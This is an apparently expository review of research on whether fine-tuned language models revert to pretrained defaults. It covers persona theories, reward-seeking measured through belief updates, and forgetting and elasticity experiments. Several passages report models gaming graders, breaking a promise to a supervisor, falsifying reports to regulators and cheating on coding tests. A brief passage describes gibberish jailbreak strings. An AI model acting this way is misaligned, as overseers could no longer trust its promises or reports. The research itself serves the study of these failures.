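Marks and colleagues don't know how much of a model's behaviour the Assistant's traits explain. They describe a range of possibilities that differ in whether anything besides the simulated characters has goals.

At one end of the range of views, the model is like an operating system and the characters are programs running on it. Post-training may add simple mechanisms, such as a filter that blocks sexual content, but all goal-directed behaviour comes from the characters. Anyone who fully understood the Assistant character could then predict what the fine-tuned model would do, apart from mistakes caused by the model simulating the character badly.

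On the router view, post-training also creates a mechanism that chooses between characters, and this mechanism can serve a goal that none of them has. Suppose a model can simulate Alice, who knows about events up to 2025, and Bob, whose knowledge ends in 2020. Developers train it to answer questions well but to deny knowing anything about the 2024 Olympics. It could learn to simulate a version of Alice who lies, or it could switch to Bob whenever the Olympics come up. Switching to Bob would deceive users even though neither character lies. Such a mechanism would probably be simple and might work badly in situations unlike its training, so an agent could lapse because the mechanism had chosen the wrong character.

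At the other end is the view of the model as a shoggoth, a shapeless monster from H. P. Lovecraft's stories that people in AI often draw wearing a friendly mask. On this view, the model itself has goals, possibly very alien ones, and plays the Assistant only as long as this serves them. In a sufficiently unusual situation, it could drop the character and pursue those goals openly.

The evidence so far fits neither extreme well. Outside the chat format, fully trained models mostly continue text as base models do, with no sign of a hidden goal. But Claude Sonnet 4.5's bias in the coin-toss test shows that the Assistant's preferences can affect text that the Assistant isn't supposed to be writing, which wouldn't happen in a pure predictor of documents. Supporters of the operating-system view can reply that the Assistant's traits carry over to the other characters. Post-training also creates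 some new features, often related to refusals or to the chat format. In a study by Minder and colleagues, these made up less than 1% of the total, but we can't infer what they do from how few there are.

Marks and colleagues also give a theoretical reason to expect that goal-directed behaviour comes mostly from characters. A base model can already simulate people pursuing many different aims, so the easiest way to make it a good assistant is to adapt that ability, much as evolution adapted the same forelimb bones for different uses. The argument is stronger if post-training mainly brings out abilities that the base model already has, but the evidence for this is mixed. One study found that models struggle to learn encryption schemes that were rare in their pretraining data, while another found that small models learned to solve difficult chess puzzles apparently from scratch.

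### Does reinforcement learning teach models to seek reward?

Reinforcement learning can produce goal-directed behaviour without any characters to adapt. Networks that started with random weights learned to play chess, shogi and Go better than any human, without seeing any human games. The second view is that enough reinforcement learning similarly builds new drives in a language model, even though the model starts with many characters.

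Researchers have studied reward-seeking more than any other drive. A reward-seeking model acts on its beliefs about what its grader (the automated process that scores its outputs) rewards. Reward-seeking is hard to detect because, whenever the grader rewards helpfulness, a model whose goal is a high score behaves identically to one whose goal is to help the user.

Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, separated the two by changing what models believed. They made two copies of a model and trained each on thousands of invented documents, such as memos and news articles. For one copy, the documents described a grader that rewarded one style of code and users or developers who preferred another. For the other copy, the preferences were the other way round. The documents never described how AI models behaved, so the models couldn't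 simply imitate them. Højmark and colleagues then gave both copies the same tasks and measured

gap = logit(rate of style A if the grader prefers A) − logit(rate of style A if the grader prefers B)

where logit means log odds. In each case, the users or developers prefer the opposite style from the grader. A positive gap means that the model tends to side with the grader.

They gave the grader and someone else conflicting preferences because simpler versions of the test had failed. A model that learned only that graders like a certain style might reasonably infer that users like it too. They also left the preferences out of the prompt, because a capable model might recognise the test and give whatever answer the testers seemed to want.

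To check the method, Højmark and colleagues trained versions of gpt-oss-120b, an open model from OpenAI, to please the grader, the user or OpenAI's leadership. The test mostly identified whom each version had been trained to please, but the version trained to please users slightly favoured the grader on three of the four sets of tasks. They suggest that this training had to overcome what the model had learned before. In their earlier attempts, the models often went back to following OpenAI's rules about whose instructions come first, which means they reverted to earlier post-training rather than to the base model.

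They then tested four checkpoints, or saved stages, from a reinforcement-learning run of OpenAI's o3. The run was meant to improve capabilities and included no safety training, so these weren't public versions of o3. Across 14 sets of coding tasks, the later checkpoints sided more with the grader against users, OpenAI's leadership and a fictional EU law. The gaps for pairs without the grader changed much less. The increase was clear on short Python problems, but results were mixed on a set of more realistic programming exercises.

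In another task, the model had to promise a supervisor not to use a certain editing tool, and could then finish the task only by breaking that promise. The documents now described either a grader that rewarded finishing the task by any means and leaders who wanted honesty, or the reverse.

| o3 checkpoint | Breaks its promise if the grader rewards finishing | Breaks its promise if the grader rewards honesty | Gap in log odds |
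|---|---|---|---|
| Early | 40% | 24% | 0.7 |
| Late | 87% | 9% | 4.2 |

The 87% was close to how often the late checkpoint broke its promise before it had read any of the documents, so the documents didn't teach it to break promises. Learning that the grader rewarded honesty did change its behaviour. A second task, in which the model could falsify reports to regulators, showed the same pattern.

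Højmark and colleagues also tested models that others had trained to cheat on coding tests. Swapping the preferences in the documents changed how often gpt-oss-120b used the grader's preferred style by 33 percentage points before this training and by 86 points after it. For Kimi K2.5, the shift rose only from 2 points to 15.

### A drive is not a habit

These experiments resemble the tests psychologists use on rats, except that they change the link between an action and its reward rather than the reward's value. The late o3 checkpoint responded strongly to this change, so its promise-breaking was goal-directed, with the grader's approval as the goal, rather than a habit in the psychologists' sense.

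"Reverting to what was rewarded" can mean two things. An agent with a habit repeats the actions that training reinforced, even when they no longer bring reward. Similarly, the agents that Liu and colleagues studied sometimes took a recorded action after their task had changed. A reward-seeking agent abandons the reinforced actions as soon as it believes that something else scores better. Both kinds of agent can ignore the user, but only the reward-seeker should respond to news that the scoring has changed.

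These results don't show that the base model lacked the drive. The earliest o3 checkpoint had already been through some reinforcement learning, and gpt-oss-120b favoured the grader before anyone trained it to cheat. The experiments show that reward-seeking can grow during training, but they didn't test whether agents fall back on it when a task becomes difficult.

### Why varied training might favour a general drive

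A trait can spread during reinforcement learning even if nobody means to reward it, provided that it tends to occur in responses that score well. *Trait Hitchhiking in LLM Post-Training* (2026) describes this with the Price equation, which biologists use to study natural selection. In its simplest form, where selection changes only how common each response is,

change in average trait = Cov(weight, trait) / average weight

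The weight is the factor by which training multiplies a response's probability before rescaling, and Cov is the covariance. Suppose that 20% of a coding agent's responses include reasoning about how the tests will be scored. Of these, 40% pass, compared with 15% of the rest, so 20% pass overall. If training keeps only the passing responses, the covariance is 0.04 and the average weight is 0.2. The share of responses with such reasoning rises by 0.04 / 0.2 = 0.2, from 20% to 40%. The equation depends only on how often the reasoning and success occur together, so the share rises even if the reasoning doesn't cause the success.

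If no response shows the trait, the covariance is zero and selection can't make the trait more common. A real network can still acquire new traits, because every update changes weights that also affect responses it has never produced. Even so, much of the dispute over whether a drive is "new" may be about traits that the base model shows very rarely.

*Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (van der Weij et al., Apollo Research, 2026) introduces Trait Selection Decomposition, a mathematical framework for measuring which training pressures make a trait more common. Variety in training is one pressure that could help a rare trait become common. Højmark and colleagues point out that tracking the grader's preferences scores well across many environments, while a trick that suits one environment may be useless in the next.

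A simple calculation shows how this could happen. Suppose that each training environment can be beaten by its own trick, which the agent uses in 10% of its attempts there. A general strategy, working out what the grader rewards, succeeds in every environment, but the agent uses it in only 0.1% of attempts. A basic form of reinforcement learning strengthens each strategy in proportion to how often the agent uses it successfully. With one environment, the trick gets 100 times as much reinforcement as the general strategy. If the same amount of training is spread evenly across N environments, each trick gets only 1/N as much reinforcement, while the general strategy gets the same total. The general strategy therefore gets more reinforcement than any single trick once there are more than 100 environments, or more than 1,000 if it started out ten times rarer.

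The toy model in *Physics of RL* gives a similar result, in which enough variety can make reward-seeking dominate however rare it is at first. The boundary where it starts to dominate is roughly a straight line when variety and the initial frequency of reward-seeking are both plotted on logarithmic scales. But this is only a toy model, and the o3 experiments can't show whether variety, rather than the amount of training, caused the increase, because they compared stages of a single run.

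A strategy that the agent uses more often at the start gets more chances to earn reward, so its early advantage grows. Geodesic's *toy models of initialisation effects on rl dynamics* illustrates this effect and examines how a model's state before heavy reinforcement learning shapes the outcome. Pretraining could therefore influence which drive a model ends up with, even if that drive was barely noticeable in the base model.

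Redwood Research's *Fitness-Seekers* argues that reward-seeking has no special status among the motivations that training could select. For example, one agent might care about the reward for a whole training episode and another about the return on a particular action. The two could behave alike in training but differently afterwards.

### Telling the two views apart

Suppose that a coding agent learns that nobody will test or grade its work. If it has been playing a conscientious engineer, it should carry on much as before, because conscientious people still care about their work when nobody is checking it. If it has been seeking the grader's approval, it no longer has a reason to do what its developers intended, and Højmark and colleagues expect such a model to generalise poorly in this situation. This experiment works only if the agent believes that nobody is checking, which is hard to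 arrange with models that often suspect they are being tested.

The persona view also predicts that traits will come in the combinations found in human writing, as with the bird names and the 38 states, and that reframing a training example will change what the model learns from it even if the response and the reward stay the same. A drive for reward gives no reason to expect either. The drive view predicts that a model's behaviour will follow its beliefs about the grader even where this doesn't fit the character it otherwise plays. It also predicts that this effect will be strongest in settings that resemble the model's reinforcement learning.

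The o3 results fit the second view better, but they don't rule out the first. Human writing describes many students who study only for the exam and employees who work only to hit their targets, and reinforcement learning might have selected a character like that. Researchers could test this by checking whether the late checkpoint's focus on the grader depends on features that already represented such people in the base model.

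The views differ most on what happens as post-training increases. If post-training only selects characters, more of it should make the Assistant more consistent, and when the Assistant does lapse, it should still resemble a recognisable person or fictional AI. If post-training builds new drives, the lapses should increasingly reflect what the training environments rewarded rather than the pretraining text.

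Marks and colleagues concede that the persona view may hold less well as post-training grows. They expect much larger post-training to create more opportunities for goals that belong to no character, and to make models less like their base models. Yet their impression, which they didn't test by measurement, is that the view didn't become a worse guide to AI assistants during 2025, when post-training grew substantially. The increase in the o3 run was measured, but only in one model without safety training.

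The two views may also become harder to distinguish over time, because each new base model learns from text about earlier AI systems, including accounts of models that gamed their graders. If pretraining already supplies a character that behaves this way, an increase in reward-seeking during post-training will no longer be good evidence that post-training has built a new drive.

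## Does the pretrained default survive inside a fine-tuned model?

An agent can fall back on its pretrained behaviour only if something in the network can still produce it. None of the theories guarantees this, because fine-tuning usually changes the same weights that produced the default. Moskovitz and colleagues could bring out their simulated agent's default by switching off one of its two networks, but a language model has only one network.

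A default can also survive in part. A model that no longer writes French might still understand it. Or it might have lost both abilities but relearn them faster than a model that never had them. We wouldn't necessarily expect the model to start writing French again in either case.

### Fine-tuning removes behaviour before it removes representations

Luo, Lee and colleagues (2026) studied this in *Two Timescales of Forgetting in Fine-Tuning of Language Models*, using an artificial language whose rules they knew exactly. Each symbol expands into a pair of symbols, and four rounds of expansion produce a sentence of 16 tokens. In the main experiment, every symbol had six possible expansions, which work like synonyms. Luo and colleagues pretrained a small network on this language, then removed three of each symbol's expansions from the language and continued training the network on sentences that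 used only the other three.

At first, about half of the expansions in the model's own sentences were ones that had been deleted from the new training data, but this share soon fell to nearly zero. To test whether the model could still interpret the deleted expansions, Luo and colleagues replaced an expansion in a sentence with a deleted synonym and compared the network's internal activity for the two versions. The activity stayed almost identical long after the model had stopped producing deleted expansions, and began to differ only after orders of magnitude more training. Until then, the model also predicted the ends of sentences about as well as possible, even when the earlier parts contained deleted expansions.

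The two losses have different causes, which Luo and colleagues identified by varying the learning rate, η. Their training method moves each weight by roughly η per step, however strong the training signal is. If the steps all go in the same direction, a weight has moved by about η × t after t steps. If their directions are random, the steps partly cancel and the weight has moved by only about η × √t. The number of steps it takes to move a weight by a given distance is therefore proportional to

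- 1/η under a steady push
- 1/η² under random noise

Cutting the learning rate to a third should make a change take three times as long if a steady push causes it, and nine times as long if noise does. Across three learning rates (η), the time taken to lose the old behaviour scaled as 1/η, and the time taken to lose the representations behind it scaled as 1/η². So fine-tuning actively suppresses the behaviour, while the representations decay as noise builds up in the weights.

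In a further experiment that supports this, Luo and colleagues changed the training objective so that it stopped lowering the probability of tokens that were already very unlikely. The use of deleted expansions then levelled off at a low rate, but the representations decayed on the same schedule as before. Pulling the weights strongly enough towards their pretrained values preserved the representations for the whole run without bringing the behaviour back. This result may not hold for the KL penalty that developers use, because that penalty applies to a model's outputs and not to its weights.

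The same order of events appeared in real languages. Luo and colleagues pretrained a model with 34 million parameters on documents that switched at random between English and French, then fine-tuned it on English alone. French disappeared from the model's output well before 100 training steps. Its internal representations of French began to degrade only after about 100 steps, when those of coherent sentences became more like those of shuffled ones. A model whose fine-tuning stopped at that point relearned French almost immediately. After 1,000 steps or more, relearning took nearly as long as it did for a model that had only ever seen English. English and Turkish gave similar results, although they have less in common than English and French.

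One hundred steps is about 3.3 million tokens, or a thousandth of this model's pretraining data. Ordinary post-training often uses far more text than these 100 steps, but we can't conclude that it erases the default, because its data rarely excludes a whole language and this model was tiny. When Luo and colleagues fine-tuned models of up to 1.5 billion parameters to use one style of code formatting, they found a similar separation only in some cases. They tested only supervised fine-tuning. Reinforcement learning tends to keep a model closer to its starting point, so it might well preserve more of the default.

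Luo and colleagues also tested for fallback directly. They gave the fine-tuned model the first half of a sentence, in which each expansion had a 50% chance of being a deleted one, and let the model write the second half. The model used almost no deleted expansions, even while it could still interpret them. So a default can survive as an ability to interpret text, but familiar pretraining text may not bring the behaviour back.

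This seems to conflict with the example in which Claude continued a request for a cat poem as a notebook file. A likely reason is that Luo and colleagues' fine-tuning data had the same format as the test, whereas Claude's post-training probably included little text without chat formatting. If so, whether a default returns depends both on whether the network still has the representations and on whether fine-tuning suppressed the default in that kind of context.

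### Splitting a fine-tuned model in two

Another approach is to measure how much pretraining and fine-tuning each contribute to a particular response. Nuti, Franzmeyer and Henriques (2025), in *TuCo*, do this layer by layer. In most language models, each layer takes a list of numbers, calculates an update and adds it to the list. Nuti and colleagues run the fine-tuned model, but at every layer they also calculate the update that the base model's version of that layer would have made to the same list. This is the pretraining component. The fine-tuning component is whatever remains:

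fine-tuning component = fine-tuned layer's update − base layer's update

They add up each component over all the layers at the prompt's last token and define

Tuning Contribution = F / (P + F)

where F and P are the sizes of the two totals, each found by adding up the absolute values of its entries. If the pretraining total has a size of 90 and the fine-tuning total a size of 10, the Tuning Contribution is 0.1.

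The ratio is lower for text that resembles pretraining data. Nuti and colleagues compared excerpts from web pages with conversations between a person and an assistant. In eight of the nine models they tested, a randomly chosen conversation had a higher ratio than a randomly chosen web excerpt at least 89% of the time. In the ninth, the figure was 63%. Adversarial prompts that get round a model's safety training also tend to lower the ratio.

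The fine-tuning component affects behaviour too. Nuti and colleagues multiplied it by factors between 0.75 and 1.25 as the model ran. A factor of 1 gives the ordinary fine-tuned model, and 0 would give the base model. Raising the factor from 1 to 1.25 made Llama 2 13B agree 24% more with statements of Christian belief. Choosing the best factor for each subject in a broad knowledge test improved average scores by between 1% and 2.7% over the ordinary fine-tuned model.

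The split into two components is pure algebra. Any number b equals a + (b − a), whatever a is, and in the same way one could split a fine-tuned model into an unrelated model of the same shape and a remainder. Nuti and colleagues prove that the decomposition exists for every fine-tuned model, without any assumptions about how the model works inside. Its existence therefore can't be evidence that a particular model contains two systems, a pretrained habit and a trained goal, and the ratio need not show which one controls its behaviour.

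The finished network doesn't calculate the components separately either, and researchers need a copy of the base model to find them. The lesion experiments on rats are stronger evidence for two controllers, because damage could remove either one and spare the other. To show something similar in a language model, researchers would have to restore the default by disabling a part of the fine-tuned network itself, without impairing the model in general.

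The ratio varies with the prompt, which is useful evidence because the algebra doesn't guarantee it. The variation suggests that fine-tuning changes a model's processing less when the input looks like a web page. But the ratio measures only the size of the change, and a small fine-tuning component could still reverse a decision at one of the critical tokens that Vassoyan and colleagues describe.

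A high ratio doesn't show that the output has moved away from the default, either. Nuti and colleagues gave Llama 2 7B prompts with more and more examples of refusals, followed by a harmless question. As the refusals increased, the final internal states of the fine-tuned and base models at first became more alike, while the Tuning Contribution rose. A base model that sees enough refusals will probably continue the pattern, so both models could reach the same answer even though fine-tuning had a large effect on the computation leading to it.

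### Elasticity

*Language Models Resist Alignment* (Ji, Wang and colleagues, 2024) argues that pretraining continues to influence a model after fine-tuning, an effect it calls elasticity. Resistance is a pretrained model's tendency to keep its original behaviour, and rebound is a fine-tuned model's tendency to return quickly towards that behaviour when someone trains it to undo the fine-tuning.

Their argument relies on the link between prediction and compression. It takes about log₂(1/p) bits to store a token to which a model gives probability p, so a model that predicts a dataset well can also compress it well. Ji and colleagues treat training on several datasets as compressing them together with limited capacity. Large datasets then matter more, because a poor fit to them adds more to the total. Under their assumptions, when a small new dataset disturbs the model, the damage to each existing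 dataset is inversely proportional to its size. In other words,

size of dataset × change in KL divergence from that dataset

is about the same for all of them. They compare this to two springs joined end to end, where the same force stretches the weaker spring further. If the pretraining data is 1,000 times larger than the fine-tuning data, a disturbance that moves the model 0.1 nats away from the fine-tuning data moves it only 0.0001 nats away from the pretraining data.

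This argument treats the model as having learned all the datasets together, but in practice developers train on them in sequence, and networks often forget earlier material as they learn something new. The size of the pretraining data is therefore not enough to predict which behaviour will last. Ji and colleagues consider the main limitation of their theory to be an assumption about how the data is distributed.

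To test for resistance, they fine-tuned base models and saved three checkpoints. They then trained earlier checkpoints on answers from later ones, and vice versa. Training later checkpoints on answers from earlier ones gave a lower training loss in all 27 comparisons, although the gap ranged from almost nothing (0.1719 against 0.1721) to about 0.1. This consistency doesn't require a pull from pretraining. A later checkpoint has already passed through the earlier one's state, which might be enough to make that state easier to return to.

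To test for rebound, Ji and colleagues fine-tuned models on between 1,000 and 10,000 examples of good behaviour, such as safe answers, and then on up to 2,000 examples of the opposite. Models trained on more good examples started with better scores, but their scores dropped faster and ended worse. The decline then slowed, which Ji and colleagues take as a sign that the model was nearing its pretrained behaviour. Rebound was stronger in larger models and in models with more pretraining. However, the second round of examples taught bad behaviour directly, so scores could have fallen because the models were learning from those examples rather than returning to their default.

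More importantly for fallback, rebound happens when someone fine-tunes a finished model again. A deployed agent's weights normally stay fixed while it works, so elasticity doesn't predict what the agent will do with a strange input or late in a long task.

### Tests of the elasticity claim

Harmless training data is a better test of elasticity because it doesn't teach the opposite behaviour. In *Continual Safety Alignment via Gradient-Based Sample Selection*, Bach, Nguyen and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned two instruction-tuned models on ordinary instructions and measured the KL divergence from both the pretrained and instruction-tuned models. They compared examples that produced large gradients with examples that produced moderate ones.

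| Model and examples | Divergence from pretrained model | Divergence from instruction-tuned model |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen-2.5-7B, strong pull | 0.14 | 0.25 |
| Qwen-2.5-7B, moderate pull | 0.18 | 0.17 |
| LLaMA-3.1-8B, strong pull | 0.51 | 0.14 |
| LLaMA-3.1-8B, moderate pull | 0.68 | 0.06 |

The examples with a strong pull left both models closer to their pretrained versions and further from their instruction-tuned ones. This is decent evidence for elasticity, because it measures the direction of the change and not just a drop in safety. But Llama ended up much closer to where it had started than to the pretrained model. The examples with a strong pull were also mostly tasks that needed short answers, while instruction-tuned models tend to write long ones. Learning to answer briefly might bring a model closer to its base version without any general tendency to return. Bach and colleagues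 also checked whether these examples pushed the weights back along the path of the earlier alignment training. They found only modest correlations (0.18 to 0.41) in the final layer and none in the middle layers.

*Alignment Dynamics in LLM Fine-Tuning* tested whether rebound depends on the kind of fine-tuning. It trained base models to refuse harmful requests, either with one fixed sentence or with varied replies, and then trained them on general instructions unrelated to safety. Models that had learned the fixed sentence became unsafe faster than those that had learned varied replies, even when compared from the same starting level of safety. If rebound came only from pretraining, it isn't obvious why the two groups would differ.

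The same study found that bad behaviour is just as easy to reverse. Misaligned models needed only a few steps of benign training to return to baseline, and later became misaligned again faster than they had the first time. So behaviour learned in fine-tuning, like behaviour learned in pretraining, can persist after the model seems to have lost it.

A model can return to its old behaviour without the network returning to its old state. In *Does Fine-Tuning Undo Activation Steering?* (2026), researchers edited a model's weights to change its behaviour and then fine-tuned it. The old behaviour recovered, but across 20 runs the fine-tuning cancelled an average of only 0.09% of the edit. The fine-tuned model produced similar behaviour in a different way, so we can't tell from behaviour alone whether the original default survived.

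### Changing what the model learned before post-training

If pretrained dispositions survive, changing the pretraining data should change how the finished model behaves, even when the post-training stays the same. Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Alignment Pretraining* by pretraining four 6.9-billion-parameter language models from scratch. The models differed only in what their training data said about AI. For two of them, about 1% of the data consisted of invented documents, such as news articles and stories, in which AI systems behaved well or badly.

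Tice and colleagues then asked each model to act as an AI assistant and choose between two actions, one of them misaligned, such as deceiving its developers to preserve its own goals. The invented documents covered scenarios like those in some of the questions but not others. Before post-training, the models chose the misaligned action this often:

| Pretraining data | Questions the documents covered | Other questions |
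|---|---|---|
| Ordinary web text | 45% | 40% |
| Most discussion of AI removed | 31% | 22% |
| Stories of badly behaved AI added | 51% | 40% |
| Stories of well-behaved AI added | 9% | 6% |

All four models then went through identical post-training on conversations and human-style preferences. When prompted to be a helpful, honest and harmless assistant, the model whose training data included documents about well-behaved AI chose the misaligned action 9% of the time on questions those documents covered, compared with 34% for the model trained on ordinary data. The persona selection model would predict this, since the documents make a well-behaved Assistant more likely from the start.

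The model pretrained on text about badly behaved AI fits the pattern less well. After post-training, it behaved better than the model pretrained on ordinary data. Tice and colleagues suggest that a model exposed to plenty of bad behaviour may be easier to train out of it. So pretraining can still affect a model's behaviour even when the disposition it produced doesn't survive post-training.

The post-training was also poorly suited to removing these dispositions. Its safety examples were mostly about misuse, such as requests for dangerous information, whereas the questions were about deception and seeking power. A disposition may well persist when post-training does little to target it, as the reweighting view predicts, but that doesn't show it would survive training aimed at it. Tice and colleagues also didn't use reinforcement learning on reasoning tasks, which is now a large part of post-training.

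OpenAI's *How far does alignment midtraining generalize?* (2026) trained a model similar in size to o4-mini on about 340 million tokens of the same invented documents. This stage is called midtraining because it comes between pretraining and post-training. One copy of the model was trained on documents about well-behaved AI, another on documents about badly behaved AI, and a third skipped the stage. All three then received reasoning training on mathematics, code and question answering, but no safety training.

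On the questions from Tice and colleagues' study, the three models still ranked in the expected order, though the differences were smaller. In more realistic conversations, the two midtrained models mostly scored about the same, and at least as well as the one that skipped midtraining. In one test, the model trained on documents about badly behaved AI did better than the other midtrained model. Tests where the models worked as agents showed no significant difference on average. On most of the conversation tests, all three models improved during reinforcement learning, which made more difference than the choice of documents. OpenAI's researchers acknowledge that 340 million tokens may have been too few, but the result gives little reason to expect a disposition learned from stories to carry over to an agent's work.

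In *Stress-testing Alignment Midtraining*, Baines, Bostock and colleagues (2026) looked more closely at what it takes to override such a disposition. Their models, the largest with about 110 billion parameters, chose which of five trading ships to send on a route. They midtrained the models on documents about dispatchers who either followed a charter of rules or maximised profit, then trained them on 8,192 examples of the task in which both motives led to the same choice. Finally, they tested the models on cases where the motives conflicted.

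After 190 million tokens of midtraining, the largest model followed the charter 90% of the time if the midtraining text was about the charter, and maximised profit 92% of the time if the text was about profit. So the earlier disposition determined what the model did when later training favoured neither the charter nor profit. But when 164 of the later training examples (2%) favoured profit over the charter, charter-following fell from 90% to 13%. In the reverse case, profit-seeking fell from 92% to 46%.

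This is hard to reconcile with the idea that the larger dataset determines behaviour, since the conflicting examples contained thousands of times less text than the midtraining documents. The idea could still hold if ordinary pretraining already favoured the cheapest option, which would also explain why profit was harder to dislodge. The researchers invented the setting to avoid such associations, but may not have avoided them all.

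The model that now ignored the charter could still recite it, and in conversation it endorsed the charter about as often as before. Baines and colleagues also trained a smaller model using reinforcement learning without written reasoning, instead of example answers. Midtraining on the charter then had much less effect on the model's choices, even though none of the training tasks put the charter in conflict with profit. When this smaller model reasoned in writing, it often used the charter to narrow down its options, sometimes quoting phrases it had seen only in midtraining, but still chose the more profitable ship.

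## Behaviour on unfamiliar inputs

An input can be unfamiliar because its setting is new, such as a request without the chat format. It can also look familiar but call for a different response, such as a well-known riddle with one word changed. A new setting may remove the trigger that a habit depends on, while the altered riddle keeps it.

The five views differ on what an agent should do in a new setting. If the agent incurs a penalty for departing from its default, it should return to the default wherever it expects no gain from departing, which is likely where training never taught it which actions are worth more. The reweighting formula makes no prediction, because its reward and penalty applied only to training prompts. Daw and colleagues' theory of arbitration predicts that the agent will rely less on habit, since planning makes better use of limited experience. If post-training selected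 a character, the agent should do what that character would do, provided the model still treats the text it is writing as that character's. If post-training built a drive for reward, the agent should act on its beliefs about what a grader wants, though less reliably in situations that differ more from its training.

### Outside the chat format

When given a request for a cat poem without chat formatting, Claude Opus 4.6 continued it as part of a notebook file, much as a base model might. Something similar can happen within a conversation. Nasr and colleagues found in 2023 that asking an assistant to repeat a word such as "company" many times can make its output degenerate into text that resembles pretraining data. Marks and colleagues interpret this as the Assistant character breaking down and the model going back to continuing documents.

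The coin-toss test gave the opposite result. Claude Sonnet 4.5 continued a user's message with the outcome it preferred 88% of the time and with the other 1% of the time, while its base model was typically close to even. Counting only those two outcomes, the fine-tuned model's divergence from an even split is 0.63 nats, out of a possible 0.69. This shift appeared in the user's messages even though post-training had targeted only the Assistant's replies.

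The coin-toss message was closer to the post-training data than the request for a cat poem was, because it still carried the label of a user's turn, but this can't be the whole explanation. Marks and colleagues also gave Claude Sonnet 4.5 the beginning of a list of instructions for making anthrax, without chat formatting, and it always changed the subject immediately. The poem request had no chat formatting either, yet it brought out the base model's behaviour.

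One possible reason is that post-training strongly and consistently discourages seriously harmful text but puts almost no pressure on how the model continues a stray sentence. A strongly trained preference might then carry over to settings where a weakly trained one doesn't. Nobody has tested this explanation. Marks and colleagues list several others for the coin toss: the model itself may have acquired the Assistant's preferences, the Assistant's traits may have leaked into other characters, or the model may have learned to predict stories in which events go the way the Assistant would like. All of these would produce the same result, so the test can't distinguish between them. The result is still evidence against the idea that a fine-tuned model becomes its base model again whenever the Assistant isn't speaking.

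Some strange inputs defeat safety training. Zou and colleagues used an automatic search to find strings of near-gibberish that make models comply with harmful requests. The search looks for strings that make the reply open with agreement, and after such an opening the model tends to carry on agreeing. Marks and colleagues think the model is still portraying the Assistant, but badly. Nuti and colleagues found a low Tuning Contribution on adversarial prompts, but this doesn't settle whether Marks and colleagues are right. The search selected these strings because they worked, so they are poor evidence of what unfamiliar inputs usually do.

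### Likely answers and rare tasks

Well before the current generation of agents, researchers noticed that language models do better with familiar text. McCoy, Yao and colleagues (2023) argued in *Embers of Autoregression* that one can predict a language model's mistakes from its original training task, next-word prediction. Such a model should do better when the correct answer is a likely piece of text and when the task is common in its training data, even if neither factor affects how hard the task is in principle. Their experiments supported both predictions. For example, models were better at reversing a list of words when the reversed list formed a likely sequence.

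*When a language model is optimized for reasoning* (McCoy, Yao and colleagues, 2024) reports results from some of the same tests on a preview version of OpenAI's o1, an early model trained by reinforcement learning to reason at length before answering. Earlier models had done much better on common tasks than on rare variants of them, but o1 did almost as well on the rare variants. It made acronyms from the first letters of words with 100% accuracy and from the second letters with 99.9%.

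The gap came back when the tasks were harder. If every word in a list began with "i", o1 sorted the list into alphabetical order better than into reverse alphabetical order. In another task, it had to decode messages in which every letter had moved a fixed number of places along the alphabet. A shift of 13 places is common on the internet, and a shift of 12 is rare. The model handled both about equally well when the decoded message was a likely sentence, but did worse on the rare shift when it wasn't. Its accuracy ranged from 47% to 92% depending on how likely the message was. It also used more tokens on unlikely answers, and sometimes used more on rare tasks even when it was as accurate as on common ones.

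A default can persist while performance improves. Suppose a model has to choose between a rare word, which is correct, and a common word that differs by one letter. Its pretraining favours the common word by 50 to 1. If its reasoning favours the rare word by 20 to 1, multiplying the odds gives the rare word a 29% chance. If better reasoning favours the rare word by 1,000 to 1, its chance rises to 95%, although the default is just as strong. On this account, o1's mistakes on hard items come from weak reasoning and a pretrained bias together.

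### Riddles with the trick removed

Tasks that need only trivial reasoning can help show that a disposition is responsible for a behaviour. In *The Riddle Riddle*, Fascendini, McGregor and colleagues (2026) made such tasks by removing the trick from well-known riddles. In one original, a cowboy arrives on Friday, stays three days and leaves on Friday, which is possible because Friday is his horse's name. In the altered version, he leaves on Monday, and the answer is that Monday comes three days after Friday.

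Nine models, including GPT-5.4, Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, answered 30 riddles and their altered versions ten times each, and 100 people answered six items each. The models got 84.9% of the original riddles right but only 50.7% of the altered ones, while people got 50.5% of the originals and 80.5% of the altered ones right. In 90.8% of their wrong answers to altered riddles, the models had looked for a trick that wasn't there.

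Memorising the original riddles seems to have caused much of the models' trouble with the altered ones. Fascendini and colleagues gave each model the first 40% of each original riddle and asked it to continue word for word. The better a model could recite a riddle, the more often it solved the original and the less often it solved the altered version. If the models were just bad at this kind of question, knowing the original shouldn't have made the altered version harder.

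The comparison with people is less informative because Fascendini and colleagues excluded responses from participants who already knew the riddle, whereas the models had memorised many of the riddles. A person who has told the joke about the horse for years might well give the old answer too. Suspecting a trick is also fairly reasonable when someone describes an ordinary event and asks how it is possible. Fascendini and colleagues accept that looking for a trick may be statistically rational, but reply that the models still fail to check whether the question needs one.

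Gemini 3.1 Pro did much better than the other eight models. It got 91% of all the items right and mostly switched to a literal answer when the trick was removed, so learning to predict text doesn't make the error unavoidable. All nine models answered without extended reasoning, and the experiment doesn't show how they would have done with it.

### Noticing a change and ignoring it

Marks and colleagues say that models give bizarre answers to altered riddles because the underlying model has limited abilities. They compare the underlying model to an author whose character gets the boiling point of water wrong because the author doesn't know it. Poor arithmetic is unlikely to explain the answers to the cowboy riddle, since all of these models can presumably add three days to Friday. But they might be unable to notice that the riddle has changed.

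Jang, Kim and colleagues (2025), in *Reasoning Model is Stubborn*, separated these possibilities. They wrote 84 mathematics problems and 80 puzzles that closely resembled well-known ones but contained a new condition. In one, the rabbits from the famous problem about breeding pairs were permanently infertile, so their number should never change. For each response, another language model judged from the first 15 paragraphs whether the model had taken in the conditions. Jang and colleagues then calculated how often the final answer was correct among only those responses that had. The puzzle results for models that can run with or without extended reasoning were:

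| Model | Reasoning | Took in the conditions | Correct when it had |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-32B | Off | 84% | 74% |
| Qwen3-32B | On | 96% | 38% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | Off | 89% | 80% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | On | 80% | 66% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | Off | 94% | 70% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | On | 94% | 69% |

Qwen3-32B detected the new conditions more often with reasoning on than with it off, but acted on them much less. It tended to dismiss the change in its reasoning. For example, when a problem stated that the rabbits were permanently infertile, it interpreted this as temporarily infertile and solved the usual problem. The same model does better with reasoning off, so it has the ability to solve the changed problems, and a disposition to solve the familiar ones better explains its failures.

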